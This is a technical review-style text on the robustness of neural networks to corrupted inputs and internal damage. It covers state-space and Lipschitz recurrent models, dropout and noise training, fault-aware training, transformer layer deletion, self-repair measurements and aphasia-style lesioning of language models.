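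The weakness is that each Mamba block computes its step size from the current element alone, as *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains. The first block could learn to ignore readings of 80 degrees if real temperatures never get that high, but it has much more difficulty with a sensor stuck at 21, because 21 is a normal reading. Later blocks can detect the fault more easily because their inputs already contain information about earlier elements. Mamba also mixes neighboring elements in a convolution, but this covers only a brief stretch of the sequence.

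An input error can do more damage through a gate than through a fixed weight. Changing the gate value g by some amount changes the state by that amount times the difference between the new content and the old state, so a slightly wrong input can erase a large stored value if it falls where the gate responds steeply. A nearly closed gate lets in little new noise, but it also preserves old noise. With g = 0.02, each step multiplies existing errors by 0.98.

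Contraction does not rule out this failure. Two copies of the layer that read the same sequence converge because 1 − g is less than 1, but a corrupted element in one copy's input changes that copy's gate. *The Cost of Long Memory* (2026) adds that models with input-dependent decay can be far from contractive on some inputs and still be stable overall. An average rate of forgetting may therefore be a poor predictor of the next corrupted element's effect.

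It is also unclear how much trained models rely on the step size. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (Bhattacharya, 2026) measured which parts of the hidden state carried the signal in Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters. These parts changed with the input, mainly because of B_t, the term that determines where in the state the input goes. The step size contributed almost nothing. Bhattacharya did not test corrupted inputs, so the step size could still matter for filtering noise, but its effect needs to be measured because it can't be inferred from the equation alone.

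### Lipschitz recurrent networks

Three years before Mamba, Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to build stability into the recurrent update itself. A function is Lipschitz if a change in its input can change its output by at most a fixed multiple, which is the role L plays in the error recursion. Their hidden state changes continuously according to

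dh/dt = A h + tanh(W h + U x + b)

The linear term A h pulls the state back, while the tanh term can push two nearby states apart. Erichson and colleagues proved that if an equilibrium exists and the weakest pull from A is stronger than the greatest push from W, the state converges to that equilibrium from any starting point. With a single unit, A = −2 and W = 1, the difference between two states shrinks at a rate of at least 2 − 1 = 1, so at most 37 percent of it remains after one unit of time.

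A strong pull would also erase the memory, so A and W are built partly from matrices that rotate the state without shrinking it. This slows the memory's decay, but training can still move the weights out of the region where the proof applies.

The robustness tests used images of handwritten digits, which the networks read as sequences of 98 steps before naming the digit. The perturbations were adversarial, meaning an algorithm with full access to the network computed small changes to make it fail. The algorithms were projected gradient descent and two versions of DeepFool, which limit the size of the change in different ways.

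| Network | Gradient descent | DeepFool, limit on total change | DeepFool, limit per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 88.5% | 69.6% | 44.5% |
| Antisymmetric | 84.7% | 83.4% | 44.3% |
| Lipschitz | 93.0% | 89.2% | 54.1% |

The Lipschitz network was the most accurate in all three tests and was also less sensitive to random noise. But the antisymmetric network, which has a local stability guarantee by design, did worse than the plain neural ODE against gradient descent and no better against the second DeepFool attack, so a stability guarantee did not reliably predict how the networks ranked. The Lipschitz network also has a linear term, so stability may not be the only reason for its advantage.

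The comparison did not include an LSTM. Naming a digit at the end of a sequence is also easier to protect from noise than predicting every element. Erichson and colleagues tested speech prediction too, and their network had a much lower error than published LSTMs, but they used only clean recordings.

### A stability penalty that left forecasts unchanged

Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, ran a more direct test of stability as a route to robust forecasts. They worked with passivity, a property from control theory. A passive system can store or lose the energy that its input supplies, but it cannot create more. They measured the energy in a hidden state h as

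V(h) = ½ hᵀ P h

where P is a matrix that weights the parts of the state, and required at every step that

V(h_{k+1}) − V(h_k) ≤ u_k y_k − β ‖h_k‖²

Here u_k is the input, y_k the output, and β sets the minimum rate of energy loss. The inequality holds for every state and input if a matrix computed from the model's parameters at that step has no positive eigenvalue. During training, Zubić and Scaramuzza added a penalty proportional to the largest positive eigenvalue, averaged over steps.

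In a toy tracking task with a two-unit state, the penalty reduced the state's largest value from 18.4 to 1.9, while the tracking error rose from 0.073 to 0.081. Stable systems can also differ in memory. In another simulation of two stable systems, one took about 23 seconds after the input stopped to decay to the level the other reached in 4 seconds.

The main experiment used SST, a forecaster that combines a Mamba branch for long-range patterns with an attention branch for recent ones. Zubić and Scaramuzza trained it with and without the penalty on seven datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather, at four forecast horizons from 96 to 720 steps, for 28 pairs of dataset and horizon. At test time they corrupted the input history in five ways: random noise, spikes, masked blocks, amplitude shifts and holding the last value. They left the targets clean.

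| Average over the 28 pairs | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast error, clean input | 0.385804 | 0.385815 |
| Forecast error, corrupted input | 0.70808 | 0.70809 |
| Violation of the stability condition, corrupted input | 0.02345 | 0.00512 |
| Largest size of the hidden state, corrupted input | 0.26651 | 0.25588 |

Going by these averages, the penalty reduced violations under corruption by 78 percent, and the hidden state became slightly smaller. Corruption still raised the forecast error by the same amount in both versions.

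Zubić and Scaramuzza suggest two reasons. The rest of the network, which the penalty did not constrain, may have absorbed much of the effect of the corruption. The model also never encountered corrupted inputs in training, so it could not learn to use its more stable state. The first explanation is incomplete, because the error rose by more than 80 percent and the network clearly did not absorb most of the harm. A simpler possibility is that corrupted values reached the forecast through the attention branch, regardless of the penalty. In a related test, the model gave its Mamba branch only about 31 percent of the weight.

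The treatment was also mild, shrinking the hidden state by only 4 percent. On clean data, the largest eigenvalue fell from 2.60 to 1.90, still well above the zero that the stability condition requires. The experiment therefore does not rule out a benefit from a fully stable forecaster, but it shows that a large improvement in an internal stability measure is not evidence of better forecasts.

Even full stability would not protect against every kind of corruption, because it does not help the network identify false readings. If a sensor is stuck at 21 degrees, a stable forecaster settles into the state it would reach if the temperature were constant, and forecasts from that state. The recursion's upper bound on the error still holds, but d now includes the full difference between the false and true readings at every step.

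A network can be robust even when noise moves its hidden state far from the undisturbed one. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) found that training with noise made networks more robust, but the distance between their disturbed and undisturbed states did not explain the improvement. The number of dimensions over which the disturbed states spread mattered more. The output weights can cancel errors in some directions and amplify them in others, so a large error can be harmless while a small one changes the prediction.

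## Training with noise and dropped units

Ordinary training does not optimize a network to tolerate damage, because every unit works and no weight is corrupted. Designers can train for tolerance by damaging the network while it learns. The best-known method, dropout, disables random units during training. It is usually used to keep a network from memorizing its training data, but it also trains the network to work without some of its units.

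### How dropout spreads the work

For each training example, dropout silences each unit with probability s and strengthens the rest:

h̃_i = r_i h_i / (1 − s), where r_i is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise

Dividing the surviving units' outputs by 1 − s keeps each unit's average output the same, so the trained network can use all its units without adjustment. Some versions skip this division during training and multiply every unit's output by 1 − s afterward.

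Suppose the network's output is a weighted sum y = Σ w_i h_i and the target is t. The squared error, averaged over all possible masks, is

E[(t − ỹ)²] = (t − y)² + (s / (1 − s)) Σ_i w_i² h_i²

The second term is the variance caused by the masks. Suppose the target is 1 and s is 0.5. Two units that contribute 10 and −9 give the right total, but they add 181 to the average error because either one is badly wrong without the other. Two units that contribute 0.5 each add 0.5, and ten that contribute 0.1 each add only 0.1. Dropout therefore discourages units from depending on particular other units. The term has the same form as the variance that El-Mhamdi and colleagues derived for random failures, which also falls when the output is spread across many units.

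Dropout only approximates real unit failure. During training, it scales up the outputs of the remaining units, but nothing does this after a real failure. If three of the ten equal units fail, the output falls to 0.7 of its normal value, an error that never occurred in training.

Dropout can still help. Senysh and Bychkov (2025), in *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation*, used it to train a small feedforward network designed so that each unit runs on its own cheap microcontroller. They report that the network keeps its accuracy when up to 15 percent of its units fail, but this figure does not show how much of the tolerance comes from dropout. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that feedforward networks tolerated dead units better when the dropout rate in training was close to the failure rate in use.

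### Variants for recurrent networks

A fresh mask at every time step can destroy a recurrent network's memory. Applied to the memory cell of an LSTM, ordinary dropout gives

c_t = d_t ⊙ (f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t)

where d_t is the mask. If the mask silences 10 percent of the cells at each step, a stored value has a 35 percent chance of surviving ten steps and a 0.5 percent chance of surviving 50. Early users avoided the problem by masking only the connections between layers, as Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues (2016), in *Zoneout*, recount. That protects the memory, but the network never practices losing recurrent signals.

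Another solution is to draw one mask and keep it for the whole sequence. In a simple recurrent network, the update becomes

h_t = φ(W (d ⊙ h_{t−1}) + U (m ⊙ x_t))

where the masks d and m stay the same at every step. A silenced unit is missing for the entire sequence, which makes this variant the closest rehearsal for permanent unit loss. Scaling needs care, however. If the designer multiplies the state by 1 − s at each step after training, a 10 percent dropout rate leaves only 12 percent of a memory after 20 steps.

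Recurrent dropout masks only the new content, so the old memory is safe:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + d_t ⊙ i_t ⊙ g_t

Zoneout, which Krueger and colleagues introduced, makes random units keep their previous values instead of setting them to zero:

c_t = d_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + (1 − d_t) ⊙ (f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ g_t)

In zoneout, a 1 in the mask means the cell skips the update. The same rule applies to the hidden state h_t, with a separate mask. After training, the network replaces the random mask with its average. Zoneout therefore simulates a unit's brief failure to update rather than its permanent failure.

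Krueger and colleagues designed zoneout to make recurrent networks less sensitive to small disturbances of the hidden state. Adding it to an LSTM language model that already used dropout between its layers lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 77.4. This is evidence that zoneout improves prediction, but they tested only intact networks on clean data, so the result doesn't show whether it improves fault tolerance.

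The same gap affects the comparison between LSTM and hierarchical temporal memory. Cui and colleagues did not train their LSTM with dropout, and nobody appears to have published a fair test since. A fair test would train an LSTM with and without dropout, give it enough units to spread the computation across them, and lesion the same fraction of each network.

### Why small noise acts as a penalty

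Adding a little random noise to the hidden state is a gentler form of damage, and its effect on training is easier to calculate. Suppose noise σξ_m enters the state at each step m, where the values in ξ_m are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let Φ_m describe how a small change at step m alters the final state. The final error is then approximately

e ≈ σ Σ_m Φ_m ξ_m

The loss ℓ near the undisturbed final state h is, to second order,

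ℓ(h + e) ≈ ℓ(h) + gᵀe + ½ eᵀHe

where g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. Averaging over the noise removes the middle term, because positive and negative errors cancel. Products of noise from different steps also average to zero, which leaves

E[ℓ] ≈ ℓ(h) + (σ²/2) Σ_m tr(Φ_mᵀ H Φ_m)

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Training with noise is thus roughly the same as training without it and adding a penalty on sensitivity.

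For the linear unit h_t = w h_{t−1} + x_t with squared error, the penalty over a long sequence is σ²/(1 − w²). It grows from 1.3σ² at w = 0.5 to 5.3σ² at w = 0.9, so noise pushes the unit toward a shorter memory. In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) derived the penalty for a broad class of recurrent networks and also warned that noise could reduce long-term memory.

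An error adds to the penalty only to the extent that it changes the loss. A network can lower the penalty by shrinking errors or by moving them into directions that its output weights map to zero.

The approximation holds only for small noise, so it is little help in predicting the effect of losing half the units or flipping an exponent bit. It also needs smooth activation functions, which excludes the common ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero. The simple formula leaves out a term that comes from the curvature of the network's own updates. Lim and colleagues show that this term can be negative and is sure to be negligible only if the state changes in very small steps, and ordinary recurrent networks take larger ones.

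The noise must also leave the average state unchanged. Dropout inside an LSTM's gates changes it, as Dieng, Ranganath and colleagues (2018) point out in *Noisin*. If dropout at a rate of 0.5 turns an input of 2 into either 0 or 4, the average output of a tanh unit is 0.50 instead of 0.96. The middle term then no longer cancels, so the total effect of the noise need not be a penalty.

Lim and colleagues tested the idea on the Lipschitz network of Erichson and colleagues, which read images of digits one pixel at a time. They added noise to the hidden state only during training, then corrupted the test images. The table shows average accuracy over ten training runs.

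| Corruption of the test images | Trained without noise | Trained with noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 98.4% | 98.9% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 78.9% | 92.2% |
| Random noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 47.1% | 73.5% |
| 10% of pixels set to black or white | 73.5% | 85.5% |

The two networks have the same design, so the improvement comes from the noise. The benefit extended from noise in the state to noise in the input, probably because input errors reach the output through the same state. But the task was again to name a digit, not to predict every element of a sequence.

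### Noise while memorizing a sequence

Noise can also help a network that stores sequences and plays them back. Zhang, Zhang and Stepanyants (2021), in *Noise in Neurons and Synapses Enables Reliable Associative Memory Storage*, modeled a recurrent network of neurons that either fire or stay silent. Each neuron learns which pattern of activity should make it fire at the next step. In the noisy network, neuron i fires if

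Σ_j J*_ij X*_j > h*_i

The asterisks mark the three sources of noise. Spiking errors change the inputs X, so that a neuron seems to fire when it should not or fails to fire when it should. Synaptic noise changes the connection weights J, and intrinsic noise changes the firing threshold h.

Zhang and colleagues measured reliability as the probability of complete recall. They started the network from the correct first pattern, added synaptic and intrinsic noise at every step, and checked whether it played the whole sequence without straying far from it. They averaged over 100 networks, with 1,000 recalls per network. Recall was reliable if the synaptic and intrinsic noise had been slightly stronger during learning than during recall.

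Part of this gain could come from shorter sequences. Zhang and colleagues filled each network to its capacity, and noise during learning lowers that capacity, so the networks trained with noise held shorter sequences, which have fewer chances to fail. They therefore also calculated how much information a network returned on average, which depends on length as well as reliability. This amount was also highest with some noise during learning, even when recall was free of noise.

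Training with noise makes a neuron more robust by prolonging learning. A simple learning rule changes the neuron's weights only after a wrong output, so it can stop when the total input is barely on the correct side of the threshold. Noise keeps causing errors in these borderline cases, and each correction moves the total input further to the correct side. Lu and Wu built the same protection directly into their sequence attractors by requiring a margin κ. Zhang and colleagues show that, when the input has no spiking errors, learning with noise has the same solution as learning with a margin proportional to the noise strength.

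### Injecting the expected faults

Fault-aware training replaces generic noise with the faults that the designer expects in use, such as flipped bits or inaccurate weights. The same approach works for inputs, where designers can train the network on misspelled text or masked sensor readings. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) reports that, with a 1 percent loss of accuracy allowed, the image classifier MobileNetV2 could handle 3 times more faults after this training. Its accuracy without faults did not change. But faults in the 32-bit parts of the network were so large that they made training unstable, so those parts were assumed to be protected by hardware.

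Much of the recent work on transformers concerns analog chips, which store weights as electrical conductances. These chips save energy, but the stored values are never exact. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ABNAT*, simulated such errors by multiplying each stored bit by a random factor around 1. They compared ordinary training, noise training, and their own method, which also teaches the noisy network to copy the attention patterns of a clean one. Their most complete comparison used a small image transformer, with a separate noise-trained network for each noise level:

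| Standard deviation of the noise | Ordinary training | Noise training | Noise training with copied attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 87.6% |
| 10% | 64.3% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| 15% | 10.1% | 71.5% | 78.7% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 58.9% | 70.1% |

Noise training turned a collapse into a gradual decline, although it did slightly worse than ordinary training at the lowest level.

The results for language models are much less encouraging. At 20 percent noise, Pythia-160M, a small open language model, had a perplexity of 7,682 after noise training and 1,813 when Yao and colleagues added copied attention. For the larger Pythia-2.8B, their method lowered perplexity from 2,330 to 941, which is still too high for the model to be useful. The models trained on only about 262,000 tokens, so longer training might help. These figures compare two kinds of noise training, so they do not show how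 much noise training itself helped.

State space models seem to benefit too. In *QS4D*, Siegel, Yang and colleagues (2025) added noise to the recurrent weights of a model that classified pictures read as sequences of pixels. Accuracy fell more slowly as noise increased if the model had trained with the same noise. Training with coarsely rounded weights also gave some protection, since rounding is a kind of noise, but less than training with the actual noise.

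Tests that remove parts of a sequence model after such training are rarer. In *Two kinds of robustness are not the same*, Kurosawa (2026) built a detector of earthquakes and machine faults with eight parallel arms and three output heads, and randomly disabled arms and heads during training. On very noisy recordings, the detector scored 0.899 when intact and 0.853 with only one arm and one head left, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kurosawa did not train a version with all the arms and heads always active, so the training may not account for all of this tolerance.

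### When the faults change

A network trained to tolerate one fault rate can be less tolerant of another. In *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers at one noise level and tested them over a wide range. They measured each network's accuracy across that range as a percentage of the best attainable by training a separate network for every level. On the CIFAR-10 image set, networks trained at a fixed level reached 72.3 percent, while those trained at varying levels reached 97.3 percent. On the harder Tiny ImageNet set, varying the level raised the result from 38.5 to 89.9 percent. A designer who does not know the exact fault rate should therefore train on a range of rates.

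Training a network to tolerate one kind of fault sometimes helps it tolerate another. *BayesFT* (2022) reports that dropout made a small feedforward network more tolerant of both missing and drifting weights. Kurosawa's detector was also trained with randomly silenced sensors, which raised its score on very noisy recordings from 0.603 to 0.899. Two convolutional networks given the same sensor training coped with the loss of four of their eight sensors as well as Kurosawa's detector did, but they scored about 0.5 on the noisy recordings, no better than chance.

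Too much noise can prevent learning. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports tests of MobileBERT, a compact language model, on answering questions about a text. The model scored 87.5 out of 100 after training with a noise level of 0.02, peaked at 89.3 with 0.067 and fell to 87.4 with 0.09. Training collapsed at 0.12.

Training for severe faults can also lower accuracy without noise. The image transformer that Yao and colleagues trained at 20 percent noise scored only 69.6 percent when they removed the noise, or 79.3 percent with copied attention. The ordinary network had scored 86.3 percent even with 5 percent noise. Copying attention in every layer also took 83 percent more time than noise training alone. Copying it in only the last four layers halved that extra time and lowered average accuracy by less than half a percentage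 point. *ESupNNet* (2026) notes that fault-aware training cannot protect a network that has already been trained and validated unless its owner retrains it.

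## Residual connections and self-repair in transformers

Transformers can often lose a whole layer and still predict well, without being trained to. Researchers usually attribute this to residual connections, which leave a route around the missing layer, and to later layers, whose output changes in ways that partly compensate for it.

### What remains when a layer is gone

A transformer layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. *QTALE* (2026), which presents a method for skipping layers, writes this as

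x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)

where x_l is the input to layer l and f_l(x_l) is what the layer computes from it. The running sum is the residual stream. It starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the current token, and by the end it also contains every layer's contribution. Deleting a layer removes one term from the sum. The other terms still reach the output, although the later layers now compute theirs from a different input.

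Residual connections let a signal continue past a failed layer. Suppose the residual stream holds a single number, which starts at 1. The first layer adds 20 percent of what it receives and the second adds 10 percent, so the stream goes from 1 to 1.2 to 1.32. If the first layer adds nothing, the stream ends at 1.1, about 17 percent lower. Without residual connections, the same two layers would output 0.2 and then 0.02, and if the first layer's output became zero, the second would receive nothing.

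The output of 1.32 is also the sum of four paths: 1 around both layers, 0.2 through the first only, 0.1 through the second only, and 0.02 through both. Each extra layer doubles the number of paths, and deleting any one layer removes half of them. The remaining paths can still carry most of the signal, as they do in this example. This split is exact only for linear layers, and transformer layers are nonlinear.

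### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted a single layer or swapped two neighboring layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Without retraining, the altered models' top prediction matched the intact model's at 72 to 95 percent of positions in a million tokens of text, and models with more layers matched more often.

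Those percentages don't apply to the first layer. Deleting it was catastrophic and left the predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer extends the embedding, so deleting it gives later layers input unlike any they saw in training. Swapping the last two layers was similarly harmful in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. In the middle of the models, swaps did less harm than deletions, which suggests that the order of some steps matters little. Order doesn't change the result in the one-number stream either, where adding 10 percent and then 20 percent also gives 1.32.

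Deeper models may be more tolerant partly because a one-layer lesion affects a smaller share of their layers, 2 percent of the 48 in GPT-2 XL compared with 8 percent of the 12 in GPT-2 small. The experiment also can't show how much of the tolerance comes from residual connections, because every model had them. Lad and colleagues suspect that dropout during training helped GPT-2, which was more tolerant than Pythia, but they did not separate the effect of dropout from other differences between the two families.

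Later tests confirm that the effect of deleting a layer depends on which layer it is. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that deleting the sixth layer of GPT-2 Medium lowered mean accuracy on a set of benchmarks by 1.6 percent, while deleting the first lowered it by 18 percent. Without its first layer, the model scored zero on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

### Longer answers from newer models

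Newer models also have dispensable layers, but removing layers does much more damage on tests that require a long answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes removing one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Removing some early layers from Qwen or some deeper ones from Llama made little difference. Removing certain others sharply lowered scores in mathematics and programming, and the position of these layers varied between models and tasks.

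*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports the accuracy of Qwen, Dream and LLaDA on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after two or four layers are removed. Qwen generates its answer one token at a time. Dream and LLaDA are diffusion language models, which start from masked text and fill it in over several passes.

| Layers skipped | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Dream-7B-Instruct | LLaDA-8B-Instruct |
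|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 | 51% | 73% | 75% |
| 4 | 26% | 14% | 74% |

Qwen lost more than half its accuracy when 4 of its 28 layers were removed. Residual connections cannot explain the contrast between Dream and LLaDA, because both have them.

The spacing of the removed layers also matters. With eight layers removed, LLaDA kept 94 percent of its GSM8K accuracy when the selection method avoided consecutive layers, but only 40 percent when it did not. This may be because neighboring layers do similar work, so a layer can partly compensate for a missing neighbor.

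These results probably differ from those of Lad and colleagues largely because of the length of the answers. Even if a damaged model has a 95 percent chance of agreeing with the intact one on each token, independently of the others, a 100-token answer will match word for word less than 1 percent of the time. Many of the changes will be harmless rewordings, but a single wrong number can make a calculation wrong.

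### Connection loss in early and late layers

Damage to individual connections also does the most harm near the input. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) removed connections from a version of DistilBERT that tags the names of people, places and organizations in text. They damaged one part of the model at a time, removing the weakest connections in that part first, without retraining. Scores fell rapidly when they damaged the earliest layers, but the deepest layers could lose many more connections before performance suffered as much.

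An error in an early layer passes through all the later ones, which can amplify it. But the task is tagging, not predicting the next word, and removing the weakest connections first does less damage than removing the same number at random.

Jankowski and colleagues also shuffled the connections within a layer. Small image classifiers fell to chance accuracy, but DistilBERT kept reasonable scores. The researchers attribute this difference to DistilBERT's residual connections, which carry the signal past the shuffled layer. The comparison is weak evidence for that explanation because DistilBERT also had many undamaged layers, whereas the image classifiers had only one hidden layer.

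### Measuring self-repair

A transformer gives every possible next token a score called a logit, which it then converts into a probability. It computes the logits from the final residual stream. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum, as long as the final normalization, which rescales the stream, stays fixed. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define the direct effect of a component i as its own term in that sum:

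DE_i = wᵀ C_i

where C_i is what the component adds to the stream and w converts the stream into the logit of the correct token. If nothing else changed after a lesion, the logit would change by exactly as much as the direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60 percent of the head's contribution.

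McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays, and replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, replacing an attention layer's output made a later attention layer contribute more to the logit of the model's preferred token. Late feedforward blocks, which often lower that logit, lowered it less. When the replaced output came from a middle layer, these changes together made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit.

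The model was trained without dropout, so a network can develop self-repair without losing units during training. Dropout might still strengthen it. Self-repair as defined here is also of little use for studying early layers, which have almost no direct effect on the logits. Removing an early layer does harm because later layers need its output.

Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text, using a million tokens for most models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in several model families, but the repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, so an average repair rate can't guarantee any particular prediction. When the same head was lesioned, the rest of the model sometimes restored almost nothing and sometimes restored more than the head had contributed, which raised the correct token's logit.

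### Normalization and canceled signals

Some self-repair comes from the final normalization, which divides the stream by its size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream from a size S to a smaller size S′, so every remaining contribution grows:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′) ΔDE

If the correct token's logit is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough guide.

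This repair helps the prediction less than the increase in the logit suggests, because normalization also scales up the logits of competing tokens. If the runner-up has a logit of 13, a 2 percent increase in both logits widens the gap between them by only 0.04.

Self-repair can also occur when a later component normally cancels part of an earlier one's contribution. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the most helpful of 11,008 neurons in the last feedforward block offset at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. In the smaller Pythia-160M, the most helpful neurons differed from prompt to prompt.

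Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that canceled signals are that explanation. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. Instead of only deleting a neuron that carried the verdict, they varied the strength λ of its signal, from 1 in the intact model through 0, where the signal is gone, to −1, where it favors the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component supported the correct verdict and fitted a straight line:

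E(λ) = own + γλ

A backup that switches on after a failure would stay at its resting value until the signal became weak enough and then rise. A component that always opposes the signal in proportion to its strength gives a line with a negative slope, γ. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. The fitted lines also predicted measurements at intermediate signal strengths fairly well.

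This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the components they tested. But Ahmad and colleagues chose these components for their connection to words about truth and falsity, so the result may not hold for all self-repair. Where it does hold, the lesion does less harm than expected because the intact model was already canceling part of the lost signal, not because it had spare capacity in reserve.

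Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports it in a hybrid vision model, where it depended on what the removed block had computed, not just on the size of the disturbance.

### Less repair in larger models

Larger models appear to compensate for less of a comparable loss. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested six Pythia models on sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names, so that the model should supply the other. They scored the models by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. They silenced the attention heads that retrieve the right name and compared the models at the point where these heads' lost direct contribution was 0.5.

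| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution lost | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in the score | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Suppression of the right name before damage | about 1.1 | about 0.2 |

Much of the difference comes from heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. In the small model, these heads strongly suppress the correct name, so more suppression can be released when the retrieval heads fail. Other attention heads also compensate less in the larger models.

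The same comparison can be made for inaccurate weights. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the score fell by only 0.54. The rounding was deliberately coarse, so these numbers are not representative of a well-compressed model.

Weaker repair in larger models may be compatible with the finding that deeper models tolerate layer deletion better. Lad and colleagues removed one layer from each model, which is a smaller share of a deeper one, while Gupta and colleagues equalized the loss. A large model may therefore be less affected by losing any one part and still be worse at repairing a loss of a given size. Repair also weakened with size in another model family, OPT, but both tests covered only this one naming task.

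### Testing damaged models for aphasia

To describe the errors in the text a model generates after a lesion, which logits don't capture, Roll and colleagues borrowed from the study of aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. Their Text Aphasia Battery tests a model's ability to produce connected text, understand words and sentences, and repeat phrases. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marks each response for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition. Human experts had checked this scoring method on 561 texts.

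The experiment lesioned seven weight matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the feedforward block (gate, up and down). The down matrix, or down-projection, compresses the block's wide internal layer back to the width of the residual stream. The experiment used five models of about 1 billion parameters and severities from 25 to 100 percent, and produced 112,426 scored outputs.

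| | Attention damaged | Feedforward block damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with at least one symptom | 56.8% | 59.4% |
| Average symptoms per output | 1.350 | 1.445 |
| Relatively more common | Problems with word form and fluency | Vague meaning, stock phrases, drifting off topic |

The contrast appeared in all three model families, but it was small. The largest reported shift for feedforward damage was in unclear meaning, which was 2.2 percentage points more common than the average across all lesions. Damage to the down-projection caused the most symptoms overall, possibly because that matrix writes the block's result to the residual stream. The attention output matrix also writes to the stream, so this explanation is incomplete.

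Symptoms also varied with the depth of the lesion. Grammatical symptoms such as missing function words were most common after damage to the earliest layers, while symptoms of word form and fluency peaked with damage about 60 percent of the way through the network. Lesions beyond about 70 percent had almost no effect on the battery results. Roll and colleagues suggest that the most essential processing happens early in the network.

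The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed no symptoms after damage to a single layer and very few after damage to pairs of components. This tolerance did not extend to damage spread across several layers. When Roll and colleagues removed 25 percent of the gate weights from several layers at once, the damage caused repetition loops in 41 percent of outputs, compared with 2 percent when they did the same to the key weights.

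### Random and targeted damage to speech

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, tried to reproduce two types of aphasia in the language model OLMo and its relative OLMoE. Broca's aphasia typically causes effortful, ungrammatical speech, and Wernicke's causes fluent speech with disrupted meaning. Each OLMoE layer contains 64 small feedforward networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token.

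To choose which units to damage, they trained copies of both models on transcripts from patients with each type and ranked the units by their contribution to this training. In OLMoE, a unit was a whole expert, so a 2 percent lesion destroyed about 20 of its 1,024 experts. They replaced the selected units' weights with random values and tested the models on a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a clinical test scored out of 100.

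Targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of the same size, especially at high levels of damage. Models with random 2 percent lesions still replied normally to "How are you today?", while OLMoE with a Broca lesion answered only "Yes" and OLMo with a Wernicke lesion answered "You are not an AI model." These examples come from one prompt, and test scores also fell as random lesions grew, so the examples show only that random damage often leaves simple speech coherent.

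The drop in score is better evidence than the diagnosis, because the test classes any score below 93.8 as aphasia and the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. Very slight damage could therefore lead to a diagnosis of aphasia. The greater harm from targeted lesions does not prove that the chosen units serve a particular kind of language, because the ranking favors units with large weights and strong training signals, which may be important for language in general. In OLMo, the units chosen for the two types of aphasia had very similar roles.

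### The dispute over human likeness

Wang and colleagues regard the damaged models as possible stand-ins for patients. Roll and colleagues disagree, because their lesioned models had a different mix of symptoms from the human speakers in AphasiaBank, a collection of clinical recordings and transcripts:

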